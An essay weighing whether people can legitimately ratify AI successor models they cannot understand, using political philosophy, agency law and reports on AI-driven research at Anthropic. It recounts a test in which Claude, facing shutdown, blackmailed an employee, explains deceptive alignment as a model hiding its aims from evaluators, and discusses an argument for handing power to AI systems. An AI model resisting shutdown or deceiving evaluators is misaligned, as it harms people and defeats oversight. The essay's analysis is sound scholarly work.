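# Whether people can legitimately approve AI systems they cannot understand

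## The approvals in question and the argument against them

Leading AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. If that continues, a company may want to build a model that earlier models designed and that no person can understand in detail. It may then ask its board, a regulator or the public to approve the plan. Such an approval might make the decision legitimate or only make it look legitimate. The dispute over this question draws on political philosophy, the law of consent and ratification, and research into how laypeople judge expert advice.

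For now the decisions rest mostly with company executives. According to Fortune (2025), Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" in an interview aired on CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025. Altman heads the rival company OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. He had also said that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* pointed out that Congress had at that time passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety. The Trump administration has since encouraged the companies to police themselves, and the White House Accord that several of them signed in September 2026 is voluntary.

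No one elects the head of a drug company either, but few people think this alone makes a new drug illegitimate, because a regulator has to approve it. Cooper's question highlights that nobody with public authority had given a comparable approval for AI. Amodei seems to want one. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* recounts a September 2026 interview in which he called it "very strange" that a private company was building the technology. He was unsure about handing it over to governments and worried that a single government could abuse it, but he favoured some form of joint governance by democratically elected ones.

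### How near the question is

A successor is an AI model that an earlier AI model largely designed. It is superhuman if it is better than the best humans at most intellectual work. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI development could lead to a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, which the company calls recursive self-improvement. "We are not there yet," Anthropic wrote. It said the outcome was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

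Three months later, Anthropic introduced an index of automation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It reported that as of August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains the levels, which run from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level called "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL5 it would find the problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a human. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

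The 26% figure needs to be read with some care because Anthropic compiled it from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. A share of tasks is also a poor guide to who designed the model, since Claude could do most of the coding and testing while people made the few choices that determined what kind of system was built.

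METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, worked with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, also with much uncertainty. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Anthropic researchers told METR that progress still came mainly from people working with AI assistance. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid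 Slowdown Calls* (2026), took METR to conclude that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

So nobody is yet asking a board to approve a successor, let alone a superhuman one, but Anthropic has begun to write about the possibility in documents for investors. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* summarises an updated stock-market filing in which the company said it might soon reach its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", though it had not found that any current model had passed it. The company also said it did not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and create new frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding of the process. Amodei made much the same point in late November 2026. He accepted that "we may want limits" on recursive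 self-improvement, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports, but did not say where they should lie.

### Standing, belief and understanding

Legitimacy is a decision-maker's moral standing to decide for others, regardless of what they believe about it. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has that standing, which surveys and experiments can measure. Legitimation is the process of producing that belief.

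Suppose a man at a village fair puts on a reflective vest, stands at the gate of a field and tells drivers where to park and what to pay, and they do as he says. If the farmer who owns the field never gave him the job, he has perceived legitimacy without legitimacy. Wearing the vest is mere legitimation, because it makes drivers believe he has the standing to direct them without giving him that standing. The farmer's daughter does have the job, but drivers may ignore her because she is wearing muddy jeans. If she borrowed a vest, that would also be legitimation, but it would be harmless because the belief it produced would be true. If both wore vests, a survey of the drivers' beliefs would not show which of them had been given the job.

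The relevant kind of approval for an AI model is ratification, in which someone entitled to do so approves a decision that others have prepared or already taken. The ratifier is the board, regulator or public whose approval a company seeks.

People can also fail to understand a system because it is opaque or because it is incomprehensible, and the two problems have different remedies. A system is opaque if people could follow its reasons or workings once someone revealed them, but they are hidden or the tools to reveal them do not exist. It is incomprehensible if people could not follow them even with full access. Suppose a bank refuses a loan without giving a reason. If the reason was an unpaid bill from three years ago, the decision was opaque, and the bank could explain it in one sentence. But if the refusal came from a formula that combines ten thousand quantities, none of which corresponds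 to anything the applicant or the bank's staff could grasp, publishing the whole formula would not help anyone understand the decision.

Outsiders do not know some things about AI development because a company withholds them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Disclosing this evidence would help outsiders, but perhaps not enough for them to understand it fully. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were still uncertain after seeing it.

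The workings of the models themselves are hard to see for a different reason, the lack of good instruments. The *60 Minutes* broadcast included an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that Claude would soon be shut down and that the one employee who could prevent it was having an affair. Claude sent him a blackmail threat. CBS News reports that Joshua Batson and his team, who study patterns of activity inside the model, found patterns at the moment of the discovery that they identified as panic. A television audience can follow that finding, so at least some of what happens inside present models looks opaque rather than incomprehensible. The evidence is thin, though, because "panic" is a human name for a pattern, and even an apt name does not explain why the model did what it did. Tony Rost, an independent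 researcher on AI governance, observes more generally in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) that such methods now work on production models but extract individual features and do not explain decisions.

### The argument

The case that approval without understanding is void has four premises.

1. Building a superhuman successor is legitimate only if those entitled to decide approve it.
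2. Approval counts only if it is informed.
3. Approval is informed only if the ratifier understands what it is approving.
4. No board, regulator or public can understand the design of a superhuman successor.

Therefore no such approval makes building it legitimate.

That conclusion follows from premises 2, 3 and 4 alone. Premise 1 adds that legitimacy requires an approval, so if no approval can count, building a superhuman successor is not legitimate, however many people vote for it. Without premise 1, the approvals would still be void, but a company might not need them.

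Many people find premise 1 attractive because a superhuman successor could affect everyone, including people who never bought or used it. Rost notes that prominent researchers regard developing superintelligence without explicit humanity-wide consent as an impermissible imposition. The premise does not specify who is entitled to decide. It could be shareholders, one government, several governments or all of humanity, and some theories of legitimacy require no approval from any of them.

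Premise 2 relies on an ordinary idea about permission. If a farmer lends a field for parking and nobody mentions that forty lorries are coming, the farmer has not agreed to the lorries. Approval is informed when the person giving it knows the facts that would matter to the decision.

Premise 3 differs from that definition because a ratifier can know the facts that matter without understanding the design. It might know who will control the successor, which tests the successor has to pass and who can switch it off, but not how it works inside. The argument also works only if "what it is approving" in premise 3 means the same as "the design" in premise 4. A ratifier that approves a plan with conditions attached may understand the plan fully without understanding the design.

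A defender of premise 3 has a good reply based on deceptive alignment, a failure AI researchers have described in which a model appears to share its developers' aims during evaluation but pursues different ones after release. People can learn from test results for most products without knowing how the products work. But if a superhuman successor could deceive its evaluators in this way, a ratifier with no independent grasp of its workings could learn little from its test results, and might not be able to trust assurances about its off switch. The facts that matter would then include facts about the design. This reply is weaker if the ratifier has other ways of telling when to trust a result.

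Premise 4 is a forecast about systems that do not exist. It requires the design to be incomprehensible, not merely opaque, because better tools or fuller disclosure could in time make approval of an opaque design informed. Rost offers the most developed support for the premise. He argues that theories of government assume a "cognitive comparability" between those who govern and those they govern, a rough parity in how their minds work, and that central requirements of legitimate rule fail without it. He is writing about an AI system that holds authority over people. In the approvals at issue here, people still hold the authority but cannot understand what they are approving, so his conclusion applies only in part. It would apply more fully if the successor, once built, came to hold power of its own.

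The word "design" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to how a model was built or to how it works inside. Engineers can already describe how they trained a model without being able to explain its inner workings. If approval required understanding those workings, it would be in doubt even for today's models, which are not superhuman. With a successor, people could also lose their understanding of how the model came to be built as it was, which is the kind of gap Anthropic described in its filing.

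Someone who rejects premise 1 must hold that a company can have the standing to build a superhuman successor without approval from anyone else. Rejecting premise 2 means accepting that a ratifier's approval can count, perhaps because of the ratifier's office or the procedure it followed, even when it lacks facts that would matter. Someone who rejects premise 3 has to say which facts a ratifier needs, if not the workings of the design, and how it could reliably learn them. Rejecting premise 4 would require showing that people could understand the design, given the right tools and explanations.

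Those who accept all four premises can take the conclusion as a reason not to build. Calls for a halt are already common, though most cite danger rather than the lack of a valid approval. Common Dreams describes a bill, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, that would prohibit superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place. The same article quotes Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, who wants companies to stop training new frontier models so that society can "deliberate broadly about how to proceed". The four premises lead to a harsher position. A pause for deliberation makes sense if deliberation could end in a valid approval, but no amount of deliberation could produce one if the design is beyond human comprehension.

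Others will be more confident that building AI systems can be legitimate than they are in any of the premises. They may say that if an approval that counts is impossible, it was a mistake to demand one. A columnist at Townhall came close to this in late 2026, when the *60 Minutes* clip was circulating again. No one elected Amodei or Altman, the columnist wrote, "and no one should have", since they answer to the market and to a government that regulates the effects of what they build. On this view, voters should not decide whether a technology goes ahead, because they cannot foresee where it leads. Yet the columnist also held that a vote can confer legitimacy without competence, which is hard to reconcile with premise 3, and that democracy belongs "in deciding who holds power and how far that power reaches". A model that outperformed people at most intellectual work might well raise that question.

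## Whether legitimacy depends on approval at all

Premise 1 makes approval a condition of legitimacy. Philosophers disagree about whether it is, and most have written about states rather than companies. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, extend the question to anyone who can make decisions that affect other people's interests without needing their agreement. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program whose risk scores American judges use when deciding whom to detain before trial. Its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over detention that only the state had held before. Stone and Mittelstadt think a new power of this kind needs its own justification. A company that hires and fires staff under existing law needs no further justification, because the law already establishes its right to do so.

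It is unclear which of these cases a successor resembles. Companies can already train AI models legally, but legislatures did not have superhuman successors in mind when they left companies free to do so.

Suppose a company wants to build a dam above a village. Its engineers are confident that the dam will hold, but none of the villagers can follow their calculations. Does the company need the villagers' approval, and would that approval be worth anything? The answers depend on where legitimacy comes from.

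### Consent

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free and equal, so no one can be subject to another's political power without consenting to it. Most people accept a similar rule in private life, where a neighbour who would manage your savings better than you do still needs your permission.

Locke knew that few people expressly agree to be governed, but he held that anyone who enjoys a country's protection, even by travelling freely on its roads, consents tacitly. David Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by staying on board, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

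A. John Simmons, the leading modern defender of strict consent theory, agrees with Hume about tacit consent. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) he allowed that silence can sometimes count as agreement, as when a chairman proposes moving a meeting and asks for objections. But those present must know what their silence will mean, and be able to object easily and without suffering badly for it. Merely living in a country does not meet these conditions. Simmons later argued, in "Justification and Legitimacy" (1999), that a state can be justified because it is better than any alternative, yet still have no right to rule people who never agreed to it. By this standard few states, if any, are legitimate.

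If consent theory applies to the dam, every villager has to agree. A majority could bind the rest only if everyone had agreed beforehand to settle the matter by vote. Locke thought people agreed to this when they joined a political society, but Simmons thinks hardly anyone has. The company's board could speak for its shareholders, who chose to buy shares under the company's rules, but not for the villagers. Locke and Simmons were writing about political power, so their reasoning applies to building a dam or an AI model only if doing so would put people at the builder's mercy in a comparable way. If building a superhuman successor would do that, premise 1 holds, and "those entitled to decide" means everyone who would be at the builder's mercy.

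A villager can consent to a dam without understanding hydraulics. She needs to know roughly how likely it is to fail and what would happen to her house if it did. Her consent would not count if the company had hidden a survey that found faults in the rock. But people can also knowingly consent to unknowns. Someone can agree to obey a government, for example, without knowing which laws it will pass. So not knowing how a successor is designed would not by itself invalidate consent.

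Most people would never have a real chance to refuse, which is a harder problem than opacity. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that automated decision systems often fail a consent standard because they are opaque and because people cannot avoid them. Disclosure might make a successor system less opaque, but someone who objected to it could hardly move to a place it did not affect.

Consent theory also makes the charge of illegitimacy less damaging than it sounds. Simmons accepts that a state without legitimacy may still be justified in doing some things, such as stopping murders. A company could say that if it built a successor without everyone's consent, it would be in the same position as nearly every government. It would then have to justify building the successor on other grounds, which is much harder for an untried technology than for stopping murders.

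### Terms that everyone could accept

John Rawls wanted a test that a real state could pass. His liberal principle of legitimacy, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), is that political power is fully proper only when it accords with a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably be expected to endorse on grounds acceptable to their common human reason.

Rawls replaced actual agreement with reasonable acceptability because free people will always disagree about religion and how to live. If every law needed everyone's agreement, there would be no laws. But if the state coerces people for reasons they could accept only by giving up their faith, it does not treat them as free and equal. Terms that people could reasonably accept, whether or not they do, avoid both problems.

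Actual approval is not part of this principle, but the constitution determines who makes which decisions, so it can still be required. The company needs a council's approval for a dam if planning law requires it, but not if a legislature has properly left dams to landowners. So for Rawls, premise 1 is true only where legitimate law makes it true. His principle also applies to constitutional essentials and basic justice. A company's research might not affect either of them, though a model that could shift power away from elected governments probably would.

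People who approve something have to give reasons of the right kind. Rawls said that on fundamental questions, citizens and officials should rely on common sense and on the methods and conclusions of science where these are not controversial. He excluded elaborate economic theories that are in dispute. A minister can therefore approve a dam based on calculations she cannot follow, because other engineers can check them and agree. A serious dispute among the engineers would invalidate her approval.

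Rawls never considered AI successors, but his account gives a fairly clear result for them. A regulator could approve a design it did not understand if researchers generally accepted the methods used to test it. Its position would be much weaker if the only evidence of safety were an earlier model's assurance, which no human researcher could check. Stone and Mittelstadt think theories of this kind have a role for automated systems but will leave many questions about the systems' legitimacy unanswered.

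### An equal say

Thomas Christiano thinks hypothetical acceptance is not enough. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that a just society advances everyone's interests equally and that people must be able to see that they are treated as equals. But people disagree about what equal treatment requires, and they tend to favour arrangements that suit people like themselves, often without noticing. If one group settled these disagreements alone, everyone else would have reason to suspect that it had neglected their interests. Christiano thinks an equal say in the decision is a form of equality that everyone can see despite their disagreement. Someone who then ignores the result treats their own judgement as worth more than other people's.

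The dam company would therefore wrong the villagers by deciding for them, even if the dam was safe and came with free electricity. Approval by the company's board would not help, since shareholders vote in proportion to their shares and most villagers have none. Approval by a regulator could help if a legislature that the villagers help to elect had set up the regulator and could overrule it.

On this account, Premise 1 holds for decisions that shape a community's common life. A decision about a superhuman successor would surely be one, but the effects would cross borders, and no existing institution gives everyone in the world an equal vote. A national legislature's approval could bind its own citizens, but it is much less clear what that approval would mean to people elsewhere.

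Votes count whether or not voters have technical knowledge, so people can approve a system by vote without understanding its design. Christiano also lets citizens leave technical means to experts. But his theory faces a problem if people cannot tell whose interests a successor system would serve. They could see that each of them had one vote, but not whether the system they had voted for would treat them as equals.

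A majority also cannot legitimately approve everything. Christiano holds that a democratic assembly loses its authority when it strips some citizens of their equal vote. A majority therefore probably could not legitimately hand lasting political control to an AI system against the wishes of the rest.

### Results instead of approval

Richard Arneson argues in "Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy" (2003) that democracy is legitimate when it produces better results over time than any feasible alternative, not because people have a basic right to a say. These results include justice and respect for people's rights, not just wealth or happiness. He reasons that a vote gives the voter a small share of power over her neighbours as well as herself, and that no one has a basic right to power over other people. He thinks such power has to be justified by what it does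 for those subject to it.

On this account, the villagers' approval matters only if asking for it leads to better dams. It might, because a company that faces a vote may take more care. But villagers who cannot tell a sound dam from an unsound one may block good dams and let bad ones through. Their ignorance weakens the case for asking them, but it does not make the dam illegitimate.

If results make a decision legitimate, a company still needs good grounds for expecting good results. It has those grounds for a dam because engineers know how dams fail. If nobody understands a successor AI system, its results are harder to predict, and a vote on it is less useful for the same reason.

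Joseph Raz gives a more exact account of how results can justify authority. According to his normal justification thesis, from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the normal way to show that an authority is legitimate is to show that a person subject to it would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to him by treating its directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. For example, a ship's captain already has good reason to avoid sandbanks. If he is likely to hit fewer by obeying the harbour pilot than by steering on his own judgement, the pilot has authority over him in that channel. Raz exempts matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Someone might choose a better spouse by obeying a matchmaker, but that would not give the matchmaker authority over whom they marry.

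The pilot's authority does not depend on the captain's consent or on his understanding of the channel. If the captain knew the channel as well as the pilot, he would not need a pilot. But he does need some way of telling that the pilot is reliable. Raz argued in "The Problem of Authority" (2006) that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, because otherwise following it would improve their decisions only by luck. The captain can ask how many ships the pilot has brought in and how many ran aground. A new superhuman AI system would have no such record, and its predecessor's record would be good evidence only if the two systems were alike in the ways that affect reliability.

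Raz's thesis is also about when people should obey directives, which is a slightly different question from the one in premise 1. A company does not issue directives to the public by training a model. The thesis would apply directly to a successor that told people what to do, or to a regulator that expected everyone to respect its decision to approve a successor.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls the inference from knowing better to having a right to rule the expert/boss fallacy, and answers the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In his view, a right to rule needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people will disagree about who the political experts are. Similarly, the company's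 engineers may be right that the dam will hold, but that does not entitle them to flood the valley.

The inference is common in arguments about AI. Stone and Mittelstadt criticise writers who treat expertise, accuracy or efficiency as if it were legitimacy. An essay from Publix, a centre for journalism in Berlin, describes a widespread belief that large technology companies may decide alone because only they have the know-how and speed to beat undemocratic rivals. Even if that were true of the companies, their right to decide for everyone else would still need a justification. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, sets three conditions for the proper use of power through algorithms. Those who use it must aim at justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to act. Knowing how to reach a good end helps to meet the first condition but not the other two.

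An outcome theorist can reply that he does not infer authority from knowledge alone, because he also holds that only good results could give anyone a right to rule. He can also turn Estlund's question on the majority and ask what makes 51 villagers the boss of the 49 they outvote. Estlund would say that a fair vote does not rely on a claim that anyone knows better, and that it also tends to produce better decisions than chance. The outcome theorist will ask why people should accept a fair vote when a better method is available.

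With this reply, the outcome theorist avoids a fallacy, but he relies on a further premise that Christiano and Estlund deny. That premise is also easier to accept for harbour pilots than for governments, because people can agree on which ships ran aground.

### Handing decisions to AI systems

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) takes the outcome-based view well beyond building a successor. This personal guest post is by Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog and was a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions in place of people, because they could be more virtuous and intelligent than humans, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. These systems would revise their values in response to moral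 arguments instead of preserving the values of people today.

He sets six conditions. There must be strong evidence that the systems are not secretly scheming, and they must be good at philosophy, willing to change their values and consistent in what they want. They must also be intelligent enough for the decisions in question and have proved themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company. If the handover comes early, he wants a legal process for people to take power back.

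Bentham's Bulldog considers the objection that denying humans a veto over a much wiser AI system would disenfranchise them. He thinks it plausible that democratic participation matters only for its results. He notes that societies already exclude children from voting, and says nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer should have a say in which treatments to develop. He compares the human veto to an amateur's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. On this view, people who cannot understand a plan should not be the ones to approve it, and their ignorance does not count against the plan.

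The chess comparison assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as winning. People accept Carlsen's superiority because the rules determine who won and anyone can look up his results. In politics, people disagree about the aims as well as how to achieve them. And although Carlsen's skill is a good reason to take his advice, it does not entitle him to take over someone else's game.

The essay also argues that keeping people in charge could disenfranchise far more beings than handing over power would. If digital minds can be conscious, they may come to vastly outnumber humans. The essay cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of a quadrillion to one, with a warning not to take it literally. A handover might then benefit billions of digital minds for every human who lost a say. Giving digital minds the vote could bring the handover about democratically, since they would soon be most of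 the electorate. This part of the argument relies on equality as much as on results, and anyone who thinks conscious digital minds are possible should take it seriously. Multiplying the benefits by the number of digital minds is less persuasive, because numbers that large would justify almost any imposition on people now alive.

Most reader objections on Forethought's site concerned control and verification. One commenter argued that governments and powerful companies can rewrite AI systems completely, so whoever controlled the systems could create digital voters in bulk and capture every institution at once. The author replied that systems under such control presumably would not be virtuous. The commenter answered that virtue would not protect a system from whoever could rewrite it, which seems right, since they could edit its character too.

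Another reader posted an AI-written argument that no test could confirm that an AI had solved ethics, because the testers would already need to know the right answers. The author discussed the same difficulty with Fin Moorhouse on a podcast, and Moorhouse doubted that AI systems could evaluate their own philosophy well enough. The next essay in the series, Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, presents a proposal from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligences that form beliefs in different ways, find out which does best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask that one the philosophical questions. This would give people the kind of record that Raz's captain needs. But the record would not cover the philosophical questions themselves, and a method that excels at physics might still be poor at ethics.

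The six conditions also reintroduce ratification, because someone has to decide that the evidence against scheming is strong enough and that the trial period went well. The essay says that "we" should hand over power once we are confident of these things, but it does not specify who has to be confident or what happens if others are not.

### Companies and people who are not their customers

People who hold the market view reject premise 1 for a different reason. They argue that a private firm needs no political mandate to build a product because nobody has to buy it. The Townhall columnist who thought no one should have elected Amodei or Altman also argued that competition protects people from tyranny in the economy, and that customers already steer AI by choosing what to use. On this view, if societies voted on every new technology, fear would stop most new technologies.

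In its strongest form, this view is a consent theory that requires consent only from investors, employees and customers, who all agree to deal with the company. Everyone else is free to ignore it. Customers do not need to understand the product. Few drivers could explain how a gearbox works, but they can compare prices and reliability, and sue if the brakes fail.

Johannes Himmelreich's claim differs from this position, though his work can look like academic support for it. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the demand that more people should take part in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment. He argues that supporters of this demand have weak grounds for it because AI does not create the need for legitimation they suppose. He also argues that broad participation would duplicate existing governance, use up resources in ways that lead to injustice,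 and create moral oversights of its own. In his view, it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt people to call for it. Yet he concludes that the executive and administrative parts of government should become more democratic. He therefore favors better regulators over mass participation, which does not imply that companies may do without either.

His point about legitimation matters most for premise 1. Stone and Mittelstadt report him as arguing that AI creates no new requirement because organisations use it within systems that are already coercive, or use it without making coercion more pervasive. They reply that legitimacy is at stake whenever someone gains a new kind of power over others, even if coercion does not increase overall. A successor that outperformed people at most intellectual work would very likely give its owner such power, though one that merely wrote better software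 hardly would. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) challenge sceptics more broadly in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identifying eight arguments against democratizing AI that they consider plausible but mistaken.

The market view is harder to apply to people who never dealt with the company. Suppose the company sells all the dam's electricity to a distant city. The villagers below the dam are not customers, so they cannot protect themselves by refusing to buy. If the dam burst, the survivors could sue, but the damage might exceed the company's assets. The agreement of investors and customers does not justify the risk to the village. The columnist accepts some regulation, and a regulator might well require a permit before construction rather than act only after a flood. The market view therefore removes the need for public approval only where a product's serious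 risks are confined to people who agreed to them, and few people who take superhuman AI seriously expect its risks to be confined that way.

### Where premise 1 survives

Premise 1 holds under consent theory and Christiano's account of democratic equality. It also holds under Rawls's account wherever a constitution that citizens could reasonably accept, or a law made under it, requires approval. Arneson's and Raz's accounts do not rely on the premise, but applying either one requires evidence about results or reliability that might not be available for an incomprehensible successor. Defenders of the market view can reject the premise only for products that do not impose serious risks on outsiders.

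The accounts that keep premise 1 support the rest of the argument less than its defenders might hope. On a strict consent theory, a successor would be illegitimate because most people had never agreed to it, even if every member of the board understood the design perfectly. A legislature could at least meet Christiano's standard for its own citizens, but his account does not make anyone's vote depend on understanding the design.

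## How much law and medicine expect a ratifier to know

Premise 2 requires approval to be informed, and premise 3 requires the ratifier to understand what it is approving. Courts and doctors have had to decide how much knowledge is enough, because directors, shareholders and patients regularly approve things they only partly understand.

Suppose an AI company has nine directors, none of them an AI researcher. The chief executive asks them to approve a successor to the company's current model, and sends them a 40-page summary on Thursday for a vote on Monday. The current model did most of the design work, but the head of research wrote the summary, which covers costs, expected abilities and test results. On page 31, the head of research admits that nobody at the company can explain why the design works.

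### Ratifying in ignorance

In agency law, an agent acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. If the agent exceeds their instructions, the principal can ratify the act afterwards and take on its consequences. Under section 4.06 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law on the subject, a ratification does not bind a principal who lacked knowledge of material facts and did not realise it.

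A principal who does realise that they lack relevant facts is in a weaker position. Judge Ikuta (2018) explained why in *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc*, a case about an unlawful text message advertising loans. A marketing company called Click Media had hired the firm that sent it. The recipient argued that Click Media had ratified the texts by accepting the benefits without investigating. Ikuta rejected this because the recipient had no evidence that Click Media knew the texts were unlawful, or knew anything that would have led a reasonable person to look into them. If Click Media had ignored such a warning sign, it would have accepted the risk that the texts were unlawful. Ikuta cited an example from the Restatement in which a principal ratifies the purchase of a chandelier without inspecting it, despite knowing that it came out of an old building. If the chandelier needs expensive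 rewiring, the principal has to pay for it.

If the head of research had left out page 31, the directors could say that they had approved the plan without knowing a material fact. Having read it, they are aware of the gap in their knowledge, and a vote in favour may count as accepting the risk. A candid warning can thus make an approval more binding. That seems odd, but the rule stops a principal from keeping the chandelier if it works and disowning the purchase if it does not. The principal could, however, have hired an electrician to inspect the chandelier, whereas nobody could inspect an incomprehensible design in the same way.

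Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains in *Ratification* that a principal can authorise an agent in advance in very general terms, but an open-ended ratification afterwards has no effect. In one of her examples, a man's lawyer settled his injury claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The man then recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates cheated clients. A Colorado court declined to hold that he had clearly ratified the settlement, since nothing he signed for the fund indicated that he was ratifying it. Similarly, directors who vote for next year's computing budget have not ratified whatever the current model designs with it. If the chief executive asks for approval before the work begins, though, agency lawyers would call that approval an authorisation, and it could be much vaguer.

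Some American courts use stricter wording. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction revised in March 2025, requires "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". That seems to rule out ratification by a principal who knowingly takes a chance. However, the relevant events are what the agent did, so Click Media would have needed to know about the unlawful texts but not how the software sent them.

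Principals can sometimes choose to remain ignorant. Section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) covers an agent who wants the principal's consent to something otherwise disloyal, such as competing with the principal. The agent must disclose the material facts unless the principal has made clear that he does not want to know them. If the nine directors owned the whole company and were risking only their own money, they could perhaps leave the 40 pages unread. But directors act for other people, and courts expect more of them.

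### Two hours at Trans Union

The best-known American case on uninformed directors began in September 1980. Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran the railcar-leasing company Trans Union and was close to retirement, privately proposed selling it to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share. Pritzker wanted an answer within three days. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on a Saturday and told almost nobody what it was about.

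According to Justice Horsey's opinion in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, the directors approved the sale of the company after about two hours. Van Gorkom spoke for twenty minutes. The directors had no written summary of the deal, and copies of the merger agreement arrived too late to study. Donald Romans, the finance chief, told them that $55 was at the beginning of a fair range, but also that his studies had tested whether a buyer could finance the purchase out of the company's own cash flow, not what the company was worth. No director asked to see the studies. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening without having read it.

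Shareholders sued, and in 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had been grossly negligent. They had not found out how Van Gorkom arrived at the price, did not know what the company was worth, and had decided in two hours although there was no emergency. Their experience did not excuse them, even though four of the outside directors ran companies and the fifth had been dean of a business school. The market price of about $38 a share did not help their defense either, because the directors themselves believed the market undervalued the company.

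The board approved the deal twice more. On 8 October it accepted amendments that nobody had yet drafted, and the final text restricted the company more than Van Gorkom had led the directors to expect. On 26 January 1981 the directors reviewed the whole history, but by then they could not withdraw without risking a lawsuit from Pritzker. Horsey accepted that a board can cure an uninformed decision by informing itself in time, which this board had not done.

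Forty pages and a weekend to read them are better than a twenty-minute talk, but the AI company's directors could still repeat the mistake of Trans Union's directors, who never asked how the $55 figure was reached. It came from a calculation about borrowing. Similarly, a reassuring score on page 12 might come from a test of whether the model was ready for customers rather than whether it would deceive its developers. The directors would have to ask what each test measured.

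Their duty covers all material information "reasonably available to them". A court would be unlikely to blame them for failing to get an explanation of the design, since nobody can give one. But it might well blame them for voting on Monday if there was no reason to hurry and outside evaluators could have tested the plan's main assumptions within a month.

### Relying on people who know more

Directors do not have to work everything out for themselves. Section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's own records, or on information, opinions, reports or statements presented to the company by its officers, employees or board committees. The protection also covers material presented by anyone else, such as an outside consultant, if the director reasonably believes that the subject is within that person's professional or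 expert competence and the company took reasonable care in choosing them.

The Trans Union directors claimed this protection, but the court rejected their claim. Horsey wrote that a report must be relevant to the decision and deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". Van Gorkom's talk did not qualify because he did not know the essential terms of the agreement he was describing. The directors did not need an outside valuation, and they could have relied on his opinion of the price if it had a sound basis. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the same court said that an expert's advice does not excuse a board for missing something so obvious that overlooking it was grossly negligent.

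These conditions count against premise 3, at least for directors, because the law lets them approve things they do not understand if they rely sensibly on people who know more. The AI company's directors could rely on their head of research for the costs and the test results. But they could not rely on him to explain why the design works, because he, much like Van Gorkom, is presenting something he cannot understand himself.

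They might want to rely on the current model, which did the design work. The section lists officers, employees, committees and "any other person", and an AI model is probably none of these. An officer could present the model's analysis in a report, but he would need a sound basis for trusting it, and it is unclear how anyone could judge that without following the analysis. So a weaker version of premise 3 still holds, in which the ratifier need not understand the design but someone it relies on must have good grounds for saying that the successor is safe. Good enough tests could provide those grounds.

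### What shareholders have to be told

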